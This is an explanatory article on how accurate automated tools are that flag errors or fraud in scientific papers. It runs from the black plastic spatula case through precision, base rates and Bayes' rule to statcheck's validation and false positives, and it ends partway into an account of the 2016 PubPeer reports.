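# How Reliable Are Automated Tools That Accuse Scientific Papers of Error or Fraud?

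## What do these tools check, and what does a flag mean?

Automated error detection tools search research papers for mistakes and signs of fraud. The simplest programs redo the arithmetic behind a reported statistic. Others compare figures across millions of publications, check that the works a paper cites exist, or look for wording typical of paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell them or places on their author lists. The newest tools, language-model auditors, use the technology behind chatbots to read a whole paper and list whatever seems wrong with it. A flag is a tool's report that a paper, or a passage, number or image in it, may be faulty. Authors, journals and unpaid investigators run these tools, and a flag can lead to anything from a corrected decimal point to a misconduct inquiry.

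### The black plastic paper

In September 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in household goods made of black plastic. Researchers from the US advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam screened 203 toys, food trays, hair accessories and kitchen tools, analysed the 20 with the most bromine, and found flame retardants in 17. They also estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult they calculated a reference dose of 42,000 nanograms, which made the estimated intake about 83% of it. But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, so the estimated intake was only about 8%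 of the reference dose.

By then newspapers had told readers to throw out their spatulas. In McGill University's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, Joe Schwarcz, who directs the university's Office for Science and Society, pointed out the missing zero. The article appeared on 6 December, according to the blog post *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024). A person caught the error, but researchers soon showed that an AI model could have caught it in seconds, as Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reported. The episode inspired projects that run language models over published papers, including The Black Spatula Project.

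Liu, Brandsma and Schreder corrected the paper twice. In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024), they fixed the multiplication and wrote that this "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". In a second corrigendum with the same title (2025), they reported that they had also misinterpreted the formula behind the intake estimate. They revised the estimate to 7,900 nanograms a day, under 2% of the reference dose, and again held that the core findings stood.

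### Four claims a flag may make

Nobody disputed the multiplication once Schwarcz had redone it, but people still disagreed about what followed from it. They disagreed because a flag can mean any of four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before: that a number is wrong, that a conclusion fails, that a paper is untrustworthy, or that a person cheated.

The paper itself may be enough to show that a number is wrong. The text included the reference dose, the body weight and their product, so anyone could check the multiplication in a few seconds.

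Showing that a conclusion fails requires knowing what it rests on. The black plastic paper had at least two conclusions. The first, that flame retardants turn up in recycled goods that have no need of them, does not depend on the multiplication. Stuart Harrad, an environmental chemist outside the study, said in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the remaining findings "were perfectly plausible". The second, that a cook's intake "would approach" the reference dose, failed. Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, thinks the problems go much further. In *A Failed Quest*, his account of trying to get the paper retracted, he argues that the intake formula applies only to utensils that sit in hot oil, and that the much-repeated figure of 85% contaminated refers to 17 of 20 items picked for their high bromine, or about 8% of the 203. The authors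 answer that they set out to detect chemicals, not to measure risk. They seem right about the detection results, since neither correction changes the laboratory measurements. Jones has the stronger case on the exposure estimate, which shrank more than fourfold between the two corrections. Settling even this much took knowledge of cooking oil and sampling, which checking the arithmetic does not provide.

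A paper is untrustworthy when readers have good reason to doubt that the work happened as described, and so should not rely on any of it. A single slip is not enough to justify that claim. In *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025) judged clinical trials against a checklist of seven domains, including governance, drop-out rates and patients' characteristics at the start. They complained to a journal when several domains raised concerns, or when a single finding pointed strongly to a breach of data integrity. An untrustworthy paper can still reach a true conclusion, for example if somebody invented a trial of a drug that really works. A journal's reputation is weak evidence that a paper in it is untrustworthy. In December 2024 the indexing company Clarivate removed *Chemosphere* from its Web of Science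 for failing editorial quality criteria, which is a reason to read the journal's papers with care but does not show whether a particular measurement in one of them is wrong.

Accusing someone of cheating also makes a claim about their state of mind. The Office of Research Integrity, ORI (2025), oversees the US rule on misconduct in federally funded health research, which requires for a finding of misconduct, among other things, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A dropped zero looks the same whether it was careless or deliberate. Duplicated images are more suggestive of intent, but Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, still found it hard to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones in individual cases. They argued that problems so widespread, across so many institutions, were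 unlikely to all be innocent errors. That is a reasonable inference about the group, but it doesn't show which problems were deliberate. James Heathers, who has developed several statistical checks, describes his methods in *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025) as tests of whether a paper's contents are consistent, "not designed to 'find fraud'".

### What the tools examine, and who runs them

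*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tools and what each one misses. Most of the tools fall into four groups, by the part of a paper they examine.

Some tools check reported numbers. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible given the number of participants. For example, if ten people each answer with a whole number, their average cannot be 3.47. These checks cannot detect fraud when someone invents plausible data and calculates the statistics correctly.

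Image tools such as Imagetwin and Proofig look for pictures that appear twice under different labels, including flipped, rotated or spliced copies. Imagetwin searches within a figure, between the figures of one paper, and against a database that held about 75 million scientific images when Aquarius and colleagues used it. It cannot detect a made-up table, and a newly generated fake image may match nothing in the database.

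A third group of tools checks text and references. Similarity checkers find copied passages, Geppetto, a tool from the publisher Springer Nature, looks for machine-generated nonsense, and reference checkers look up each cited work to see whether it exists. Current language models can write fabricated text that is fluent enough to pass the first two kinds of tool.

Language-model auditors check a paper's whole argument. lennxa, in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, quotes *Nature*'s description of how two of them work. They extract the text, tables and images, then build a long set of instructions that describes the material to a reasoning model and lists the kinds of error to look for. They may go over the paper several times, either to look for a different kind of error each time or to cross-check the results. The cost started at 15 cents a paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applied the approach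 to published AI research, and by August 2026 Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) was reporting that AI agents had found faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. These broader checks can produce flags that are harder to verify than a GRIM flag, which comes with a calculation anyone can repeat. An auditor's flag may be a paragraph about a flawed method, and someone who knows the field has to work out whether it is true.

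Who runs the tool matters as much as what it examines. Authors who check a manuscript before submission have the raw data, and a wrong flag takes them a few minutes to dismiss. The teams behind both language-model projects that *Nature* described in 2025 want researchers to use them this way. Journals screen at submission, when they can still ask for data or reject the paper, but a wrong flag at that stage may delay sound work. Volunteer investigators, often called sleuths, check papers after publication, as do systematic reviewers, who need to know which trials they can safely pool. These outsiders usually have only the published paper, and their flags are often public. Mo and colleagues warn that a wrong flag can damage reputations and use up scarce reviewing time. They want people to use such systems to choose what to examine first, never to deliver verdicts.

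### The path from flag to notice

Aquarius and colleagues documented nearly every step of the route. They had meant to review animal studies of treatments for bleeding around the brain, and changed course when they kept seeing the same images under different labels. They inspected a random sample of 80 papers by eye, then ran all 608 through Imagetwin. Together with papers that journals or other readers had already singled out, this gave 250 suspicious papers. Two of the researchers reviewed every one and cleared seven, some after hearing from authors or editors. The remaining 243, or 40% of the field, they counted as problematic. (The 243 out of 250 is not Imagetwin's success rate, because the 250 mixes the software's matches with what people had noticed.)

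The team then posted the issues it had found on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, often anonymously, and wrote to the journals or publishers. Some critics only go public or only write to the journal, but Jones did both. He published his criticism in *R&D World* in January 2025 and then wrote to the journal, whose editor later suggested that he continue the argument on PubPeer. Publicity may help. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, from 2014, found that journals were about seven times more likely to correct or retract papers whose problems had been discussed online than papers whose problems had been reported privately. The comparison was not an experiment, however, and the public cases may have differed in other ways.

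A journal that takes up a complaint normally asks the authors for an explanation and their data. If it then acts, it can issue one of three main notices, and many journals choose among them by following the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes the criteria. A correction is for a small error that doesn't change the conclusions and involves no misconduct. Grounds for retraction include clear evidence of misconduct or of unreliable findings. An expression of concern warns readers while the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is under way. Retraction does not imply dishonesty, because COPE's grounds include major errors such as miscalculation. Jones relied on that clause, but the journal chose a correction.

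By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problematic papers, retracted 19, attached expressions of concern to 7 and marked 5 as under investigation. At least 157 carried no notice. Nine of the 55 corrected papers had unresolved or new problems.

Shivantha and colleagues checked papers with a checklist rather than software, and journals handled their complaints just as slowly. Of the 891 papers they reported, journals had decided on 263: 152 retractions, 75 expressions of concern, 6 corrections, and 30 cases in which the journal saw no need to act. The other 628 were pending, and the estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months. Retractions and expressions of concern made up 86% of decisions, which the researchers take as confirmation of their methods. This is encouraging, but an expression of concern leaves the question open, and more than twice as many cases were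 pending as decided. Depending on how the pending cases end, the final share could be anywhere from 25% to 96%. Journals decide too few cases, and too slowly, for their decisions to show how accurate a method of flagging is.

### Counting right and wrong flags

To measure a tool's accuracy, someone must determine, independently of the tool, which items are faulty and which are sound. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is faulty and whether the tool flagged it. The example below uses invented counts for a tool that checks 1,000 papers for one kind of fault.

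| | Paper has the fault | Paper is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 120 true positives | 40 false positives | 160 |
| Tool does not flag it | 80 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real faults that the tool flags (120 of 200, or 60%). Specificity is the share of sound papers that it does not flag (760 of 800, or 95%). The false positive rate is the share of sound papers that it flags (40 of 800, or 5%), and always equals one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (120 of 160, or 75%).

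These numbers don't mean much unless one knows which claim the tool's users are testing. A flag on the 42,000 in the black plastic paper is a true positive if the claim is that a number is wrong, but a false positive if the claim is that the paper's chemistry is wrong. The results also depend on whether the tool counts papers, figures or single numbers. Aquarius and colleagues, for example, found 359 affected figures in 239 papers.

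The term "false positive rate" causes the most trouble, because many writers use it for the share of flags that are wrong. In the table that share is 40 of 160, or 25%, while the real false positive rate is 5%. *Nature*'s 2025 report, in the passage that lennxa quotes, spoke of a rate of false positives when it said that the Black Spatula Project's system was wrong in about 10% of the errors it reported, and heise online's *No more calculation errors?* repeated the figure as a rate of false alarms. Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?* uses the term strictly when it reports that the makers of Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, put its false positive rate at 0.01%, meaning that it wrongly flags one human-written text in 10,000. The two figures can't be used to compare the tools, because the 10% is a share of flags and the 0.01% is a share of human-written texts.

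## Why can an accurate tool still accuse mostly sound papers?

The share of a tool's flags that are wrong depends on its false positive rate and on the base rate, the share of checked papers that have the fault. Suppose a tool has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which most people would call accurate. If it checks 10,000 papers and 2% are faulty, it flags 180 of the 200 faulty papers and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 180 of its 670 flags are right, a precision of 27%, so nearly three in four of the accused papers are sound.

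The tool rarely errs on any one sound paper, but it checks 49 of them for every faulty one. If the base rate changes, the precision changes with it, even though the tool stays the same:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

### Bayes' rule

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence. A flagged paper is either faulty or sound. The share of all papers that are faulty and flagged is recall × base rate. The share that are sound and flagged is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

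precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For the example, this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls it positive predictive value.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Before the check, the odds that a paper is faulty are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 90/5, or 18. The odds after a flag are therefore 18 to 49, which is again a 27% chance. This tool's flags are right half the time when one paper in 19 is faulty, and less often when faults are rarer.

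Better recall would hardly improve precision. A tool that caught all 200 faulty papers and still flagged 490 sound ones would have a precision of 29%. Specificity matters far more when faults are rare. If the developers set a stricter threshold, so that recall fell to 60% but specificity rose to 99.5%, the tool would flag 120 faulty papers and 49 sound ones, a precision of 71%. It would miss 80 faulty papers instead of 20, which may be acceptable if a flag leads to a public accusation.

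### What a second check adds

One remedy is to run a second tool on the 670 flagged papers and act only on papers that both flag. Suppose the second tool is as good as the first. It confirms 90% of the 180 correct flags, which is 162. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it also confirms 5% of the 490 wrong flags, or about 25. Precision rises to about 87%, but recall falls to 81% because 18 more faulty papers are missed.

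Independence here means that a sound paper flagged by the first tool is no more likely than any other sound paper to be flagged by the second. That will often be untrue. Two language models may misread the same table because the same program garbled it when converting the PDF to text. Two statistical checkers may flag the same unusual but legitimate way of rounding. If the second tool repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 245 wrong flags remain along with the 162 right ones, and precision is only about 40%. Even if the second tool also confirmed all 180 right flags, precision would be 42%. The second tool is still as accurate on its own as before, since it flags 5% of all sound papers, but many of those are papers the first tool also flagged.

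Developers can measure this overlap by running both tools on 1,000 papers that experts have confirmed as sound. Each tool should wrongly flag about 50. If their errors are independent, the tools will have two or three wrong flags in common. If half the errors are shared, they will have about 25. A human reviewer's errors can also overlap with a tool's, especially if the reviewer reads the tool's explanation before the paper. A check that uses different evidence, such as the raw data, is probably more useful than another program that analyzes the same PDF.

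### Many checks on one paper

Acting on a flag from *either* tool, rather than requiring both, catches more faulty papers but also flags more sound ones. If the tools' errors were independent, they would together catch 198 of the 200 faulty papers but flag about 956 sound ones, a precision of 17%.

A language-model auditor that checks each paper for twenty kinds of error can wrongly flag many sound papers even if each check is accurate. Suppose each check has a specificity of 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of papers that don't contain the error it looks for. If the checks err independently, a sound paper passes all twenty with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so 18% of sound papers get at least one wrong flag. With a hundred checks, 63% would.

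Precision is even lower when measured by individual flags rather than by papers. If each of the 200 faulty papers among the 10,000 has a single fault, which the relevant check finds 90% of the time, the auditor makes 180 correct flags and about 2,000 wrong ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. If the checks tend to err on the same papers, the wrong flags fall on fewer papers, but their number stays the same. To keep the share of sound papers wrongly flagged at 5%, each of twenty independent checks would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%.

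A longer paper also gives a tool more chances to go wrong, because it has more numbers, figures and references to check. Ranking papers by their number of flags will therefore tend to penalize authors who report more of their work.

### Precision measured on suspicious papers

Developers often test a tool on a sample in which faults are common. With 100 faulty papers and 100 sound ones, the tool in the example would make 90 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so its developers could truthfully report a precision of 95%. On a literature where 2% of papers are faulty, its precision would be 27%. Its precision would also be high in a field with many known problems. Aquarius and colleagues counted 40% of the animal studies they examined as problematic, and at that rate the tool's precision would be 92%.

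Recall and specificity carry over better to new sets of papers, because recall is calculated only on faulty papers and specificity only on sound ones, so the proportion of faulty papers doesn't affect either. But both can still change with the kind of papers tested. If the faulty papers in the test have already been retracted, their faults may be cruder than those nobody has noticed, which would make the measured recall too high. If the sound papers all come from one field, specificity may be lower in another field whose normal methods the tool flags as suspicious.

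An investigator who has a good reason to doubt a paper can fairly start from a higher base rate. That reason has to be separate from what the tool responds to, or the investigator will count the same evidence twice.

### Estimating how many papers are faulty

Sometimes people want to know how common a fault is in a whole literature, and care less about which papers have it. The raw flag rate is a bad estimate. In the example the tool flags 6.7% of papers when 2% are faulty. If p is the true share of faulty papers, then

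flag rate = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it. In the example it gives 0.017/0.85, or 2%, which is the correct value. It recovers the number of faulty papers but does not show which of the 670 flagged papers are faulty. If a tool flags sound papers at the same rate as faulty ones, the denominator is zero and the flag rate carries no information about p.

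Nobody knows a tool's specificity exactly, and when faults are rare, the estimated share of faulty papers depends heavily on it. If the flag rate stays at 6.7% and recall at 90%, a specificity of 96% gives an estimate of 3.1% faulty, 94% gives 0.8%, and 93% gives −0.4%, which is impossible.

Suppose the developers measured the 95% specificity by running the tool on 200 sound papers, 10 of which it flagged. That result is compatible with a true specificity of about 91% to 97%, and so with a true fault rate of zero to above 4%. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. By that formula, sampling 10,000 papers contributes 0.3 percentage points of error, and the uncertain specificity contributes 1.8. Checking a million papers instead would reduce only the sampling error.

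Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test's specificity was estimated from a validation study with just 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out zero or 9%. The estimate would have been 5.7% if that one uninfected person had tested negative, and below zero if a second had tested positive.

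Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this method often produces negative estimates, but they object more to the usual confidence intervals, which treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. The correction also needs accuracy figures that are unbiased for the particular application, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, and this requirement is harder to meet. A specificity measured on psychology papers may therefore be no use for correcting a flag rate in chemistry. A report that 3% of a literature is fraudulent is not really a measurement if it relies on a tool whose specificity is "about 95%".

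### How many researchers admit to misconduct

All these calculations need a base rate, and for misconduct the most direct evidence comes from surveys of researchers. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys conducted between about 1986 and 2005, mostly in the United States. Across seven surveys, 1.97% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Across twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12% knew of someone who had.

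The wording of the questions changed the answers considerably. When Fanelli kept only questions that used the word "fabrication" or "falsification", the admission rate fell to 1.06%. Scientists were more willing to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue. Fanelli argues that self-reports must understate the problem, because scientists have good reason to hide misconduct but no reason to invent it. The figure for misconduct by colleagues is harder to interpret, since several people may report the same incident. One survey avoided this by asking only one researcher per department about the previous three years, and got 5.2%.

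The Dutch national survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), found much higher rates of fabrication and falsification. From the answers of 6,813 academics in all fields, the researchers estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2% had falsified it, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%). The response rate was about 21% at the institutions where the researchers could calculate it, and they could not tell whether respondents were typical.

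The method may explain part of the gap. For the two misconduct questions, the Dutch team used randomized response, which protects people by adding noise to their answers. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or mark "yes". If 8% are guilty, 54% of all answers will be "yes" (50% from the coin plus half of the 8%), and the researchers subtract 50 and double the remainder. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with a specificity of 50%. If careless respondents push the "yes" answers up by one percentage point, the estimate rises by two points.

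Gopalakrishna and colleagues consider their estimates more valid than earlier ones because randomized response is supposed to draw out more honest answers. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested that assumption on 6,505 people online by comparing what they reported about cheating in dice games with what they had done. Two common versions of the technique produced no less misreporting than direct questions. This weakens the case for preferring the Dutch figure but doesn't refute it, since academics protecting their careers may answer differently from online workers playing dice. The Dutch estimates of 4.3% and 4.2% also add up to almost exactly the 8.3% who had done either, which would mean that hardly anyone had done both. That is odd, because one might expect people willing to invent data to be willing to alter it as well, though the confidence intervals are wide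 enough to allow some overlap.

Other indirect methods are also noisy. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* surveyed British biologists, and none admitted fabrication when asked directly. It estimated plagiarism at 1.1% from direct questions and 4.2% from an indirect technique, and its indirect estimates for taking other people's ideas were negative.

A 2021 meta-analysis put the rate of admitted misconduct at 2.9%. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* presents this as an increase on Fanelli's 1.97%. But the newer figure includes plagiarism, which Fanelli left out, so the comparison doesn't show that misconduct has become more common.

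### From people to papers

None of these surveys gives the share of papers affected, which Bayes' rule requires, because they count people and the tools check papers. If 2% of scientists each falsified one paper out of fifty, and every paper had a single author, 0.04% of papers would be affected. If the same 2% falsified half of their papers, the figure would be 1%. Fanelli notes that known offenders have usually done it more than once, which favours the higher end. Co-authorship raises the figure further, since one dishonest author can spoil a paper with five honest ones. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, similarly complain that writers on questionable research practices often confuse how many people have used a practice with how much they use it.

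Retractions are counted by paper, and by early 2025 publishers had retracted some 0.2% of the articles published in 2022, three times the rate of a decade earlier, according to infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025). That figure was incomplete because retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to data from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, cited in the Chinese news article *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026).

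Retraction rates are also higher when counted by scientist than by paper. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) found that 3.3% of the scientists with the most career-long citation impact had at least one retraction. That is more than ten times the share of papers retracted, partly because these scientists publish a lot and each paper is another chance of a retraction.

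A retraction rate is a poor measure of misconduct because it includes honest mistakes and leaves out misconduct that nobody has found or that journals haven't acted on. Bradford reports that misconduct and other ethical violations accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026. If that share held for the 2022 articles, about 0.12% of them would have been retracted for such reasons. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, compares the rise in retractions to cancer screening, where looking harder makes a disease seem more common. A mass retraction by one publisher can also distort a year's total. Retractions in the health and basic life sciences jumped to almost 8,000 in 2023, when the former publisher Hindawi withdrew thousands of papers produced by paper mills.

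Official findings of misconduct are rarer still, because they require proof. According to the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), the US National Science Foundation made about 16 a year in the early 2010s, fewer than one for every 5,000 new grants, and many were for plagiarism. Fanelli cites two cases where closer inspection found more problems. At *The Journal of Cell Biology*, 8 of 800 submitted papers contained improperly manipulated images. Routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990 led to 2% of clinical investigators being found guilty of serious misconduct.

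A base rate for fraud anywhere from about 0.1% to a few percent of papers is therefore defensible in an ordinary literature. Both Oransky and Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who investigates suspect papers, told Bradford that journals should retract more papers, but that flawed papers would still be a small minority. As the base rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the example tool's precision rises from about 2% to 49%. Anyone who quotes a single precision for fraud detection across science is assuming a base rate that nobody has measured. Fraud can be far more common in particular fields, where the same tool would be much more precise.

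### Minor errors are common

Minor errors are much more common than fraud. The audits that led to findings against 2% of investigators found deficiencies and flaws in 10–20% of studies. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% of researchers said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice, such as keeping poor notes or leaving a study's limitations out of the paper. The journal *PLOS ONE* planned to correct about 1,000 papers for errors in details such as author names, affiliations and references, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to correct 1,000 papers, add author proof step*. These corrections had built up over two years in which the journal gave minor corrections a low priority.

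A tool that looks for any mistake is therefore right more often when it flags a paper than an equally accurate tool that looks for fraud. If half of all papers contain some small error, the example tool's flags are right 95% of the time, but only as claims that the paper contains an error. If 0.5% of the papers are fraudulent, and fraudulent papers are no more likely than others to contain small errors, only about one flag in 200 falls on a fraudulent paper. Small errors might be somewhat more common in fraudulent papers, but they would have to be far more common before a flag was strong evidence of fraud.

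In November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, postponed a report on corrections and retractions because some of its references had the wrong first names for authors. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited publications were real and supported the text. A reference checker could have correctly flagged the names, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from those flags that the references were invented.

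## How reliable are checks on reported statistics?

The numbers in a paper often depend on one another. A p-value follows from the test that produced it, and an average depends on how many people answered. Statistical checks look for reported numbers that are inconsistent with each other. When a check finds an inconsistency, either a number in the paper is wrong or the tool relies on a false assumption about how the numbers are related, which is the source of most false positives.

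### How statcheck works

Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a format set by the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036". The 2.20 is the test statistic, which measures the size of an effect against the noise in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is below .05. Anyone can calculate the p-value from the other two numbers.

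Statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, does this for whole papers. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The program converts the paper to plain text, searches it for five common kinds of test in APA format, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and compares it with the printed one. It flags a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two p-values fall on opposite sides of .05. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05", where the recalculated p-value is .06, so the result is not significant.

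Statcheck allows for rounding. A t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck does not flag the result.

One-sided tests are harder to handle. A researcher who predicted the direction of an effect may count only results in that direction, which halves the p-value. For t(28) = 2.20, the correct one-sided p-value is .018, but statcheck assumes the test is two-sided and calculates .036. It accepts .018 only if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears somewhere in the paper. A single mention covers every halved p-value in the paper, so this rule can also excuse real mistakes. The rule doesn't help when the effect runs against the prediction. The correct one-sided p-value is then .982, and the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot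 Do*, acknowledges that statcheck will wrongly flag it.

A correct flag proves that the three numbers are inconsistent, but it does not show which one is wrong. If an author types F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 but reports the correct p-value, "p < .001", statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though the paper's conclusion is right.

### How often statcheck's flags are right

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight psychology journals and found tests it could read in 16,695 papers. Of these papers, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. To test the program, they ran it on 49 papers that one of the team, Jelte Wicherts, had checked by hand with two other researchers for an earlier study. The human checkers had judged 4.3% of 1,148 p-values inconsistent. Statcheck could read 775 results and flagged 7.2% of them. Much of the gap came from 11 results printed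 as "p = .000", which statcheck counts as errors because a p-value cannot be exactly zero, and from 11 corrected for running several tests. The two methods found similar rates of gross inconsistencies, 0.9% and 1.0%.

The same team's second study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), reported sensitivity between 85.3% and 100%, specificity between 96.0% and 100%, and overall accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings. These figures cover only the results that statcheck was able to read.

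In a separate 2017 paper, the experimental psychologist Thomas Schmidt calculated from the same validation data that statcheck's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only 60%. This figure matters more than overall accuracy to an author whose paper has been flagged. A reader's comment under Nuijten's article lists the counts. Statcheck made 29 right flags and 19 wrong ones, missed 5 inconsistencies, and correctly passed 632 results, so its accuracy was 96.5%. The two figures differ so much because only 5% of the results were inconsistent. When inconsistencies are this rare, a few wrong flags lower precision a lot but barely affect accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate on this sample.

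Schmidt's main objection, which he had raised a year earlier in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), concerns corrected p-values. Suppose a researcher runs three tests and multiplies each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a fluke (a Bonferroni correction). The result t(28) = 2.20 then has a corrected p-value of .11. Statcheck recalculates .036 and reports a gross inconsistency. It would not flag a researcher who skipped the correction and printed .036. A similar problem arises in experiments that measure the same people repeatedly, where researchers often print a corrected p-value beside the uncorrected degrees of freedom. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Questioning statistics*, Statcheck flagged 35 results in two of Schmidt's own papers, and by his count only five were real inconsistencies, a precision of 14%.

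Nuijten and colleagues at first thought such corrections were too rare to matter, because the word "Bonferroni" appeared in only 96 of the 30,717 articles they downloaded. Their 2017 study found that corrections were more common than that but did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies across psychology. Researchers like Schmidt, however, still get wrong flags in paper after paper because of the methods they usually use.

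The practical remedy for false positives is to look up each flagged result. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* did this for every inconsistency that statcheck reported in its sample. According to the paper, false positives can come from corrections, one-sided tests and misread text, such as a comma used in place of a decimal point.

### Results that statcheck cannot read

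Nuijten estimates that Statcheck finds roughly 60% of the statistics in psychology papers. It generally can't read tables, and it skips any test with another number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value. Schmidt calculates that if the unread results contain errors at the same 5% rate, the program catches only about 52% of all inconsistencies.

In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, Böschen (2024) tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results. Statcheck missed results written with a semicolon instead of a comma, with square brackets instead of round ones, or with a comma in a number above a thousand. It also treated unsupported statistics as chi-square tests. For "R2(12)=.3, p<.05", where R² describes how well a model fits the data, it calculated a chi-square p-value of 1 and reported an error. Böschen concludes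 that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors.

That goes too far, because Böschen wrote a competing program, and a list of invented results can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in real papers. The objection about typing mistakes is stronger. A typo that breaks the expected format usually makes statcheck skip the result, so the program misses some of the mistakes a spellchecker should catch.

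A clean report can therefore mean very little. *Statistical heartburn* re-examined four papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about diners at a pizza buffet. Statcheck found no errors in them, but it could not read most of the tests. *Statistical heartburn* found about 150 inconsistencies by recalculating test statistics from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes, and by comparing the papers with one another.

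### The PubPeer reports of 2016

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University and one of statcheck's developers, ran the program on a large part of the psychology literature. *688,112 Statistical Results* (Hartgerink, 2016) describes how he downloaded 167,318 articles from four publishers. Two others, Elsevier and Wiley, blocked him. Statcheck found results it could read in 50,845 of the articles, and Hartgerink posted a report on each of these to PubPeer, which emailed the authors. Each report gave the number of results scanned, listed those that were "potentially incorrect" with their recalculated p-values, and included a warning that someone needed to check them by hand.

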